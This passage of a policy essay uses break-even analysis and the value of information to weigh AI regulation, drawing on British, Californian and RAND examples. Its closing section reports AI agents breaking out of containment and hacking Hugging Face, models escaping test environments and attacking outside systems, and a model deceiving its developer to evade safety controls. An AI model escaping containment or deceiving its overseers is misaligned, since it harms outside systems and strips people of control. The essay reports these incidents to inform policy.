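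**Comparison cases.** Officials can compare the break-even value with the price they already put on something similar. Sunstein suggests that the value of a statistical life could be an upper limit for many harms that fall short of death. A 2010 US Department of Justice rule was an easier case. It required more room around public toilets so that people could move from a wheelchair without help. For one group of toilet rooms, the costs exceeded the monetised benefits by about $32.6 million a year, and the department expected 677 million visits a year by disabled people. For the rule to break even, their gain in safety, independence and dignity had to be worth just under 5 cents a visit. For another group of rooms, which far fewer people would use, it had to be worth about $2.20. Most people would readily accept 5 cents but might want to think about $2.20.

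**Conditional justification.** When an agency has neither bounds nor comparisons to work with, Sunstein wants it to name the information it lacks and state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs. An AI regulator might write that a reporting duty is worth having if it prevents one $200 million accident every ten years. This doesn't establish that the duty will prevent such accidents, but it gives critics a specific claim to dispute, which later evidence could show was wrong.

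In rare cases, Sunstein concedes, none of this will help, and regulators will simply have to choose.

### The British options at break-even

All three options in the UK's 2023 assessment had negative totals over ten years, at a discount rate of 3.5%. To find the missing benefit each option needs per year, the analyst divides the shortfall by the present value of £1 a year for ten years, which is £8.317:

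Option 2: £351.1 million ÷ 8.317 = £42 million a year

Option 3: £7,510.1 million ÷ 8.317 = £903 million a year

The calculation assumes that the benefit is the same every year. The table converts these amounts into several units, using a British population of 67 million and tribunal awards for serious discrimination of £25,700 to £42,900 a case.

| | Option 1: voluntary principles | Option 2: duty on regulators | Option 3: new regulator, binding rules |
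|---|---|---|---|
| Missing benefit needed per year | £20m | £42m | £903m |
| The same, per British resident | 30p | 63p | £13.50 |
| The same, in serious discrimination cases prevented | 470 to 780 | 980 to 1,640 | 21,000 to 35,000 |
| The same, as a cut in AI-caused discrimination, if that costs £1.27bn a year | 1.6% | 3.3% | 71% |

Tribunals make these awards for hurt feelings and compensate lost pay separately, so the number of cases needed is probably lower than the table shows.

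The last row comes from an illustration that officials left out of their total, in which AI causes 1% of a £127 billion loss from workplace discrimination and regulation prevents a tenth of AI's share, or £127 million. The assessment doesn't specify whether the £127 billion is a yearly cost or a one-off sum. If it is yearly, the benefit is three times what option 2 needs to break even and about a seventh of what option 3 needs. If it is a one-off sum, the benefit covers about a third of option 2's ten-year shortfall and under 2% of option 3's, so neither option breaks even on discrimination alone.

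Break-even analysis doesn't require guessing that regulation prevents a tenth of AI-caused discrimination. On the yearly reading, option 2 has to prevent 3.3% of it to break even, which seems achievable even for a mild rule. Option 3 has to prevent 71%, which very few rules of any kind manage. These figures still depend on the guess that AI causes 1% of workplace discrimination. If AI causes 5%, option 3 needs to prevent only 14% of AI-caused discrimination. If AI causes 0.5%, option 3 could not break even on discrimination even if it prevented every AI-caused case.

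Discrimination is only one of the harms, so judging either option would also mean counting fraud, injuries and other harms. Officials also need to compare the options with each other, because an option can break even and still be the wrong choice. To break even, option 3 would have to prevent £861 million more harm a year than option 2. If option 3 prevented £1 billion of harm a year and option 2 prevented £200 million, option 3 would have a net benefit of £97 million and option 2 one of £158 million.

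### How much a rule has to reduce the risk of disaster

For a tail risk, the natural unit is a reduction in probability. If an AI disaster would cost Britain £250 billion, which is roughly the output the country lost in the first year of Covid-19, option 3 breaks even on that risk alone at:

£903 million ÷ £250 billion = 0.36%

To break even, option 3 would have to lower the annual chance of the disaster by 0.36 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.64%. If the chance is already below 0.36% a year, preventing this disaster can't justify option 3, because even eliminating the risk would not be enough.

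| Loss from the disaster | Yearly cut in probability needed, option 2 | Yearly cut in probability needed, option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | 0.42 points | 9.0 points |
| £250 billion | 0.017 points | 0.36 points |
| £1 trillion | 0.0042 points | 0.09 points |
| £134 trillion (every British life, at £2 million each) | 0.00003 points | 0.0007 points |

The last row gives a very different result, even with the superforecasters' low estimate for extinction of 0.38% by 2100, which is about 0.005% a year if spread evenly. Option 3 would break even if it removed about a seventh of that annual risk, and Option 2 if it removed less than a hundredth.

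A seventh is still a lot to expect from one country's regulator. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, and a British rule affects them only if they change their practices worldwide in order to sell in Britain. A similar rule in the United States would need much less influence abroad, so a break-even value that is implausible for a British rule could be plausible for an American one.

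Officials also have to choose the size of the loss, and insurers could help them estimate it. The US government requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers can estimate their losses from a defined event without knowing how likely it is. Their figures would leave out uninsured losses, but would give officials a lower bound for the loss in the calculation.

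There is no equivalent source for the cut in probability. The closest is RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, for which 24 American experts assessed the feasibility and desirability of 11 kinds of measure over three rounds in early 2025. They showed limited optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical with each round. But a measure that Congress is unlikely to pass could still cut the risk a lot if it passed, so their pessimism is a poor guide to whether a rule would reach its break-even value.

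### RAND and the cost of a research programme

RAND has applied break-even reasoning to AI more directly than any government. In an October 2025 RAND report, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger explored what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks to justify the costs, using cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies. Their plausible AI incidents cost anywhere from millions of dollars to billions or more, as Jackson (2026) recalls in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. In an analysis publicised in March 2026, RAND then examined whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy and secure AI could be justified under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

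The logic is easy to follow with a programme that costs $10 billion.

| Disaster the research might prevent | What has to be true for $10 billion to break even |
|---|---|
| An accident costing $1 billion | The research prevents ten of them |
| An accident costing $10 billion | It prevents one |
| A disaster costing $100 billion | It lowers the chance by 10 percentage points |
| A disaster costing $1 trillion | It lowers the chance by 1 percentage point |
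| The death of every American ($3.4 quadrillion) | It lowers the chance by 0.0003 percentage points |

These cuts apply over the whole period in which the research has an effect, so they are easier to reach than the yearly cuts in the British table.

The risk reduction in the bottom row is tiny, but the programme would not necessarily achieve it. In the baseline case of Jones's model, spending a whole year of American output removes only a quarter of a 1% risk of extinction. At that rate, $10 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0001 percentage points, roughly a third of what the programme needs to break even. It would break even if research were three times as effective as he assumed. If a few good safety techniques could remove a tenth of the risk, as some might think, the programme's benefits would far exceed its cost.

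Jackson is more interested in the top rows. He expects AI accidents to happen regularly across the economy because companies are adding unpredictable software to systems that are already complicated. He borrows this argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and leave little time to react. Each accident may fall well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cost a great deal in total, and Jackson thinks they could even make adopting AI a net loss.

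If Perrow is right, there is a limit to what a rule aimed only at prevention can achieve. Money spent on limiting the damage has its own break-even value. If a $100 billion disaster is certain to happen, a $10 billion programme of backups and emergency planning breaks even by reducing the loss by a tenth. If the disaster has only a 10% chance of happening, the programme would have to save the entire loss.

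RAND's approach doesn't need a single agreed estimate of AI risk, because readers can choose the row they find most plausible. But each row combines two unknowns, how likely the disaster is and how much the money would help, so the approach gives no answer to a reader with no view on either.

### How much lost innovation would cancel a benefit

Analysts usually apply break-even analysis to missing benefits, but it works equally well for missing costs. Suppose an American testing requirement prevents $500 million of fraud and accidents a year and costs developers $100 million a year. The analyst would then calculate how much delay to AI progress would cancel out the monetised surplus of $400 million a year.

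Delaying all AI progress by one month would cost about $1.7 billion a year using Acemoglu's productivity forecast, $3.8 billion using Penn Wharton's, and $25 billion if AI adds a full percentage point to growth every year. The surplus would disappear after a delay of seven days, three days or twelve hours respectively. If the duty held back only a tenth of AI progress, because it covered a few developers and their competitors carried on, the break-even delays would be about ten weeks, a month and five days.

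Supporters of testing should take these short periods seriously. They are also a reason to let developers run the tests during training, which may avoid most of the delay.

Break-even analysis can also test a benefit that an agency has already estimated in dollars. California's privacy agency estimated that its rules would prevent $282 billion of cybercrime over ten years at a cost of $4.8 billion. Its economists had assumed in 2024 that the rules would cut losses by 12.6%. Under the agency's projection of crime, the rules would break even if they cut losses by about 0.2%, so the weak evidence for the 12.6% figure hardly seems to matter.

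The projection matters far more. If losses stay at the $2.2 billion a year that Californians reported in 2023, the rules, which cost $480 million a year, would have to cut them by 22% to break even. If victims report only a fifth of their losses, as the economists assumed, the break-even cut falls to 4.4%. A cut of that size from compulsory security audits seems reasonable, though 22% seems ambitious. The agency could have made a respectable case for its rules this way, without relying on a forecast that Californians will lose $526 billion to cybercrime in 2036.

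### When both sides have gaps

So far each calculation has had one unknown, but most AI rules have unquantified benefits and unquantified costs at once. A rule then breaks even when:

Bu = Cu + (Cm − Bm)

The missing benefits must cover the missing costs as well as the monetised shortfall, so the break-even value rises with the size of the missing costs. For the UK's option 2, the required benefit is £42 million a year plus any uncounted costs. Officials thought that differences from other countries' rules could reduce exporters' sales by up to £480 million a year. If sales fell by the full amount and a tenth of the lost sales would have been profit, the rule would need £90 million of missing benefits a year.

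The next table applies this to an American testing requirement with monetised costs of $100 million a year and no monetised benefits. It shows by how many percentage points the requirement would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster to break even.

| Delay to all AI progress | A month costs $1.7bn | A month costs $3.8bn | A month costs $25bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
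| One week | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| One month | 0.18 | 0.39 | 2.51 |

To break even, the duty has to prevent the disaster about once in 10,000 years if it causes no delay, and about once in 40 years if it delays very productive AI by a month. Once there is any real delay, the compliance cost, which impact assessments measure most carefully, hardly affects the result.

The size of the possible disaster is related to the growth assumed in each column. AI that adds a percentage point to growth every year is much more powerful than AI that adds 0.66% over a decade, and probably more dangerous. If the possible loss is $10 trillion in the right-hand column, the required cut after a month's delay falls from 2.51 points to 0.25. Almost any rule will look bad if an official combines an enthusiast's estimate of AI's benefits with a sceptic's estimate of its dangers, and good if the official does the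 reverse.

If every combination that officials find credible falls on the same side of the break-even line, they can decide despite both gaps. If the line runs through the middle of the credible range, as it probably does for a testing requirement that causes a month's delay, the method doesn't settle the decision.

### Farber's case against the method

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that break-even analysis improves decisions in the hard cases for which Sunstein recommends it. His first reason is that agencies turn to the method when they are too uncertain to give a single estimate, so it may be too optimistic to expect them to give reliable upper and lower bounds.

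Farber is most worried about the high value. Agencies have a poor record of imagining rare disasters, and his examples include terrorists using passenger jets as weapons and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Officials who agree with each other tend to ignore contrary evidence, and an agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may start to treat the risk as zero. People also give too little weight to losses that are years away. Farber expects the White House review office to have the same habits, perhaps more strongly, because much of its work is restraining agencies it considers overzealous.

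Even sensible bounds can mislead if officials ask the wrong question about them. Take option 2, which needs £42 million a year. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it prevents £10 million of harm a year and a 10% chance that it prevents £2 billion. An official who asks whether the benefit will probably exceed £42 million will say no, and reject the rule. But the expected benefit is:

90% × £10 million + 10% × £2 billion = £209 million

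This is five times the break-even value. Farber calls it a mistake to base the decision only on whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. Comparing the break-even value with the expected benefit easily corrects the mistake, but it requires probabilities, and officials turned to break-even analysis because they lacked them.

Farber's psychological evidence is about neglected disasters, so it supports more caution about AI. But the same habits of mind could also lead officials to dismiss a small chance that a rule delays a major medical advance.

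Farber doubts the values used in comparison cases. In its analysis of a rule on sexual abuse in prisons, the US government valued preventing one rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000, and preventing certain kinds of sexual touching by staff at $600. Farber points out that the figures for rape imply that someone would accept an extra 1 in 100 yearly chance of being raped for a pay rise of about $4,000, and he sees no particular reason to believe that. A rule with a shortfall of $310 million would have to prevent 1,000 rapes to break even at the lower figure and about 650 at the higher one, and an official who saw only that result might think it was well founded. British tribunal awards have the same weakness when analysts use them to value discrimination by software, because judges set them to compensate individuals, not to measure what society should pay to prevent a case.

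Analysts' choice of unit can also influence the verdict. Option 3's break-even value can be expressed as £13.50 per resident, 0.36 percentage points of risk, or at least 21,000 serious cases of discrimination a year. A minister will probably find the rule reasonable if told only the first figure and hopeless if told only the last. Publishing the value in several units partly prevents this.

Sunstein would answer most of this by saying that officials have to decide anyway. He values quantified analysis because it directs attention to a rule's likely consequences and makes officials less likely to rely on anecdotes, dogma or the wishes of powerful private groups. An official who struggles to imagine disasters will not imagine them any better without the calculation. The calculation at least gives outsiders a figure to dispute. They had no such figure when EPA called the unpriced benefits of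 its rules important without saying how large they had to be.

That is a good argument for publishing break-even values, but a weaker one for using them to decide. The budget office's guidance treats the method as one aid among several. On Farber's reading, Sunstein would make it the controlling test in nearly all cases where uncertainty prevents full quantification. Publishing the values for the British options would clearly have been useful, because ministers would have seen that option 2 needed 63p per resident a year to break even and option 3 more than twenty times as much, whatever one's view of tribunal awards. A rule requiring ministers to reject any option whose break-even value they could not defend would have made the choice depend on figures for AI's share of discrimination that nobody had.

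Farber describes his observations as preliminary and says that a proper answer would need a detailed study of how agencies have used the method. He lists several alternatives for the cases it leaves open: formal decision rules such as weighting the best and worst outcomes, surveys of what people would pay, a fuller description of the unquantified effects, and tiebreakers that come from the statute or from the policy of an elected government. Tiebreakers suit AI legislation better than most, because Congress is still drafting it. If a law told the regulator to lean towards caution for models that could help make biological weapons, and towards speed for medical tools, officials would know what to do when the break-even point falls in the middle of the credible range.

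## Rules that produce the missing evidence

Break-even analysis doesn't settle a decision when the break-even value falls in the middle of the range that officials find credible. Some rules can narrow that range. A duty to test models or report accidents may prevent some harm directly, and it also shows regulators how often and how badly models fail. Ordinary impact assessments tend to leave out the value of this information. For example, British officials counted £2.9 million for option 2's central team to monitor AI risks, but put no monetary value on what the team might learn.

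### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something instead of before. Information that could not change an official's decision has no value in this sense.

Suppose a company has built an AI system that people would use for two years. If the system is harmless, the public gains $100 million a year from it. If it is harmful, the public loses $600 million a year. With a 10% chance of harm, the expected value is:

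90% × $100 million − 10% × $600 million = $30 million a year

If the company releases the system now and nobody can withdraw it later, the expected gain over two years is $60 million. If the government instead orders a one-year test that costs $5 million and always gives the right answer, the public gets nothing in the first year and gets the system in the second year only if it is harmless. That is worth $90 million on average, or $85 million after paying for the test. Knowing the answer raises the second year's expected value from $30 million to $90 million, so the information is worth $60 million. Getting it costs $35 million, including $5 million for the test and $30 million in expected gains lost during the first year.

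The answer changes if the government can withdraw the system and a year of ordinary use would reveal the harm. Releasing it at once then gives $30 million in the first year and $90 million in the second, which is $35 million more than testing gives. The table also includes a limited release to 5% of users, and assumes that it would reveal as much about the harm as a full release.

| Expected gain over two years, $ million | 2% chance of harm | 10% chance | 20% chance |
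|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 172 | 60 | −80 |
| Release now, withdraw after a year if harmful | 184 | 120 | 40 |
| Release to 5% of users, then decide | 102 | 92 | 78 |
| Test for a year without users, then decide | 93 | 85 | 75 |

At a 2% chance of harm, the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information, even if nobody can withdraw the system. At 20%, limited release is best. At 10%, the right choice depends on whether withdrawal is possible. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

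The value of testing also depends on the test's accuracy and length. If the test misses half of all harmful systems, the information in the 10% case is worth only $30 million, and testing is no longer worth its cost. If an accurate test takes one month instead of a year, testing gives about $168 million, more than any other option in that column.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes a similar point about proposals to delay AI until people understand its harms. If regulators learn mainly from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner. This argument is strong for a faulty customer-service bot but weak for epistemic erosion, which people may never notice, and for a leaked weapon design, which nobody can take back.

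### Why a tax on harm may not work

Economists' usual remedy for harm to third parties is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the damage its product does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* whether such a tax would work for AI, given that developers and regulators disagree about the risks.

In the model, one company sells an AI system to identical households over two periods. Buyers benefit from the system, but every sale also harms all households a little, including those that didn't buy it. Nobody knows how large the harm is. The company can sell to a small group first, though a larger group is more likely to reveal the harm. Everyone then sees the result, and the company expands or withdraws.

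Suppose there are 100 million households, a user gains $50, and each extra user costs every household an expected ten-thousandth of a cent. The total harm per user is $100. The company can charge $50 and bears almost none of the harm, so without regulation it sells the product, and society loses $50 on each sale.

A tax on damage that has already happened can keep a harmful product off the market if the company agrees with the regulator about the risk. A company that expects to pay $100 per user and earn only $50 will hold the product back. But a company that expects the damage to be $20 per user will release it, and will learn it was wrong only after people are harmed. A company that is certain its product is harmless will ignore the tax. Bankruptcy makes the problem worse, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

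The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This works in the second period, because a tax that takes all the revenue stops a harmful release whatever the company believes. It fails in the first period, when the company decides how many people to include in the test. An optimistic company expects the test to go well and lead to large sales, so it wants more test users than the regulator thinks wise. The right tax would depend on how optimistic each company is, which the regulator can't observe. If asked, companies would exaggerate their worry to lower their tax.

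Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the number of test users, then approve the system or withdraw it. In the model, every company is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each one tests on as many people as the limit allows. The regulator gets the test it wants without knowing what any company believes. If the possible harm looks small enough at the start, the regulator skips the test and approves the system immediately.

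Their formula also gives the best size for the test. Suppose a test on 1 million users would certainly reveal the harm, a test on 250,000 would have a 50% chance of revealing it, and a test on 62,500 would have a 25% chance. If the information is worth $100 million and each test user costs society an expected $100, the best test has 250,000 users, with an expected gain of $50 million and a cost of $25 million. If each test user costs $200, the best test has 62,500 users.

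Guerreiro and colleagues' result depends on several assumptions. They judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so their policy is the best one only if the regulator is right about the risk. A regulator that is too pessimistic would block useful products. They also assume that companies are never more worried about the risk than the regulator, and that a single company faces no competitors. They acknowledge that large companies may bend regulation in their own favor. They think charging for actual damage works well when companies know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risks.

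The most important assumption for catastrophic risks is that the regulator can undo the first release. If it can't, the best policy in the model is to allow or forbid the system based on the initial estimate. Testing looks useless against irreversible harm in this model only because the regulator learns mainly through limited release. Laboratory testing can still be worthwhile, as in the two-year example.

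### Keeping the option to change a rule

In finance, a real option is the right, but not the duty, to make or change an investment later. In their Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the possible harm is so large. They also want governments to monitor how rules work and to reopen decisions when new evidence arrives.

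This approach counts the value of the later decisions a rule makes possible, as well as the rule's direct effects. Suppose a strict licensing system for AI would have a net benefit of $800 million if AI turns out to be very risky, and a net cost of $400 million if it doesn't. With a 30% chance that AI is very risky, licensing has an expected net cost of $40 million, so it would fail an ordinary assessment.

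Now suppose a reporting duty costs $20 million and reveals within two years which case is true. By then licensing would be worth only $600 million in the risky case, because two years of harm would already have happened. An ordinary assessment of the reporting duty alone shows a loss of $20 million. With the option to license later, the result is:

30% × $600 million − $20 million = $160 million

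The 30% is a guess, but on these figures, starting with the reporting duty is best if the chance that AI is very risky is anywhere between about 3% and 63%. Below that range the government should do nothing, and above it the government should require licenses at once. The calculation assumes that the government would act on what it learned.

Critics of early regulation use the same idea to reach the opposite conclusion. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators also have an option to wait, holding their authority in reserve until they know more. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, add that overly strong rules reduce experimentation. A licensing system that kept products off the market would also prevent the government from learning whether they were safe.

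This is a good argument against strict rules that are hard to repeal. It is weaker against a reporting duty, because a government that waits learns little unless someone collects the evidence. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* also warns that governments will probably be too late if they start building the capacity to regulate only when the risks are obvious.

### Publishing a guess and correcting it

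Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, argue that American agencies should stop justifying rules by unquantified benefits and instead publish their best guess of the benefits' value, labelled as a guess. This would give officials an estimate they could later revise.

They imagine a factory that starts using a chemical which causes cancer in rats at very high doses. Some workers complain of headaches, but nobody has studied the effects on people. Masks would cost $1 million. An economist who counts only proven effects puts the benefit at zero and rejects the masks. An experienced official guesses that 100 workers will breathe the chemical, 1% of them will die of cancer, and half will have ten headaches each, which they would pay $20 apiece to avoid. At $6 million a life, the benefit is:

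100 × 1% × $6 million + 50 × 10 × $20 = $6,010,000

Masur and Posner reply to the objection that the 1% is arbitrary by arguing that zero is even more arbitrary. They would make the agency explain how it will test its guesses, and revisit those guesses after, say, one year or five. If the rule no longer passes the cost-benefit test with the updated figures, the agency should repeal or amend it. The White House review office would trust an agency less if the agency often had to correct its guesses.

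Break-even analysis is useful even when an agency has published an estimate. The masks break even if the chance of death is about 0.17%, so they would still be worth buying if the official's guess were six times too high. Readers can't see that from the $6 million figure alone.

Masur and Posner also looked for unquantified costs in major American rules from 2010 to 2013. They found few large ones, partly because companies have good reason to tell agencies what a rule will cost them. This suggests that the unquantified benefits of ordinary rules are usually larger than the unquantified costs. The evidence is weaker for AI rules, where the largest unquantified cost may be the loss of products that nobody has invented yet, whose future users can't send in comments.

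Under their proposal, the British guess that regulation prevents a tenth of AI-caused discrimination would have gone into the total, with a plan to check it. Such checks work badly for catastrophes. Suppose officials think the yearly chance of an AI disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After five years without a disaster, the probability they should give the higher figure falls only from 50% to 49%. Smaller accidents and near misses are more common, so records of them can change estimates faster.

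### Whether demanding evidence delays it

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, writing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that such a standard can prevent that evidence from being produced. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court.

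Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registering models, assessing their risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and the United States and Britain one each.

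They respond to the complaint about burdens by noting that documentation costs far less than a ban, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. This is convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for outside risk assessments if they delay a release. Even under Acemoglu's low productivity forecast, delaying all AI progress by a week would cost about $400 million a year.

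Opponents also fear that light rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded officials, which is the purpose of collecting it. But rules can also last for other reasons. Companies that have paid for compliance departments may not mind if smaller competitors have to do the same, and auditors earn their living from audits. Officials may also collect reports and never use them, in which case the information is worth nothing.

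### What reporting duties have yielded so far

California adopted its frontier AI law, SB 53, a year after the veto. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to escape an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state can check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues support the law, but they expect the early choices to shape how California manages AI risk for years, which lends some weight to the worry that rules persist.

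California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within a day if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the National Law Review, a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls also counts, even if no one is injured.

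In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Because the threshold is based on injuries, the reporting rule missed one of the most informative events of its first year. Near misses like this one give regulators a lot of evidence about the risk of a disaster.

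California had to seek the details by subpoena. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI while the company was disclosing more incidents. A subpoena can produce more detail than a standard form, but only about companies the state already suspects.

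Published commitments have helped outsiders check what companies do. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The group could make that accusation only because OpenAI had made its commitment public.

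The reports have given the public almost no usable information. Companies file them confidentially, and the state will begin publishing yearly summaries that combine and anonymise the incidents only in 2027 (McGuireWoods (2025)). Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

The EU has a similar reporting duty for the most capable models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that how much regulators learn from it depends on how they interpret one unclear definition. Illinois has also passed an incident-reporting law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

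Evidence about incidents has already influenced policy, though little of it seems to have come from reports under SB 53. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, a state report recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and limit AI that designs its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

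California went from a disclosure law to proposed shutdown powers in 14 months, which opponents can call the slippery slope they predicted. Casper and colleagues can reasonably answer that the proposals followed real hacks. But the case for starting with a reporting duty depends partly on whether California would relax its rules if the reports showed few problems, and nobody knows that yet. An expiry date in the law would at least force legislators to look at the reports before renewing it.
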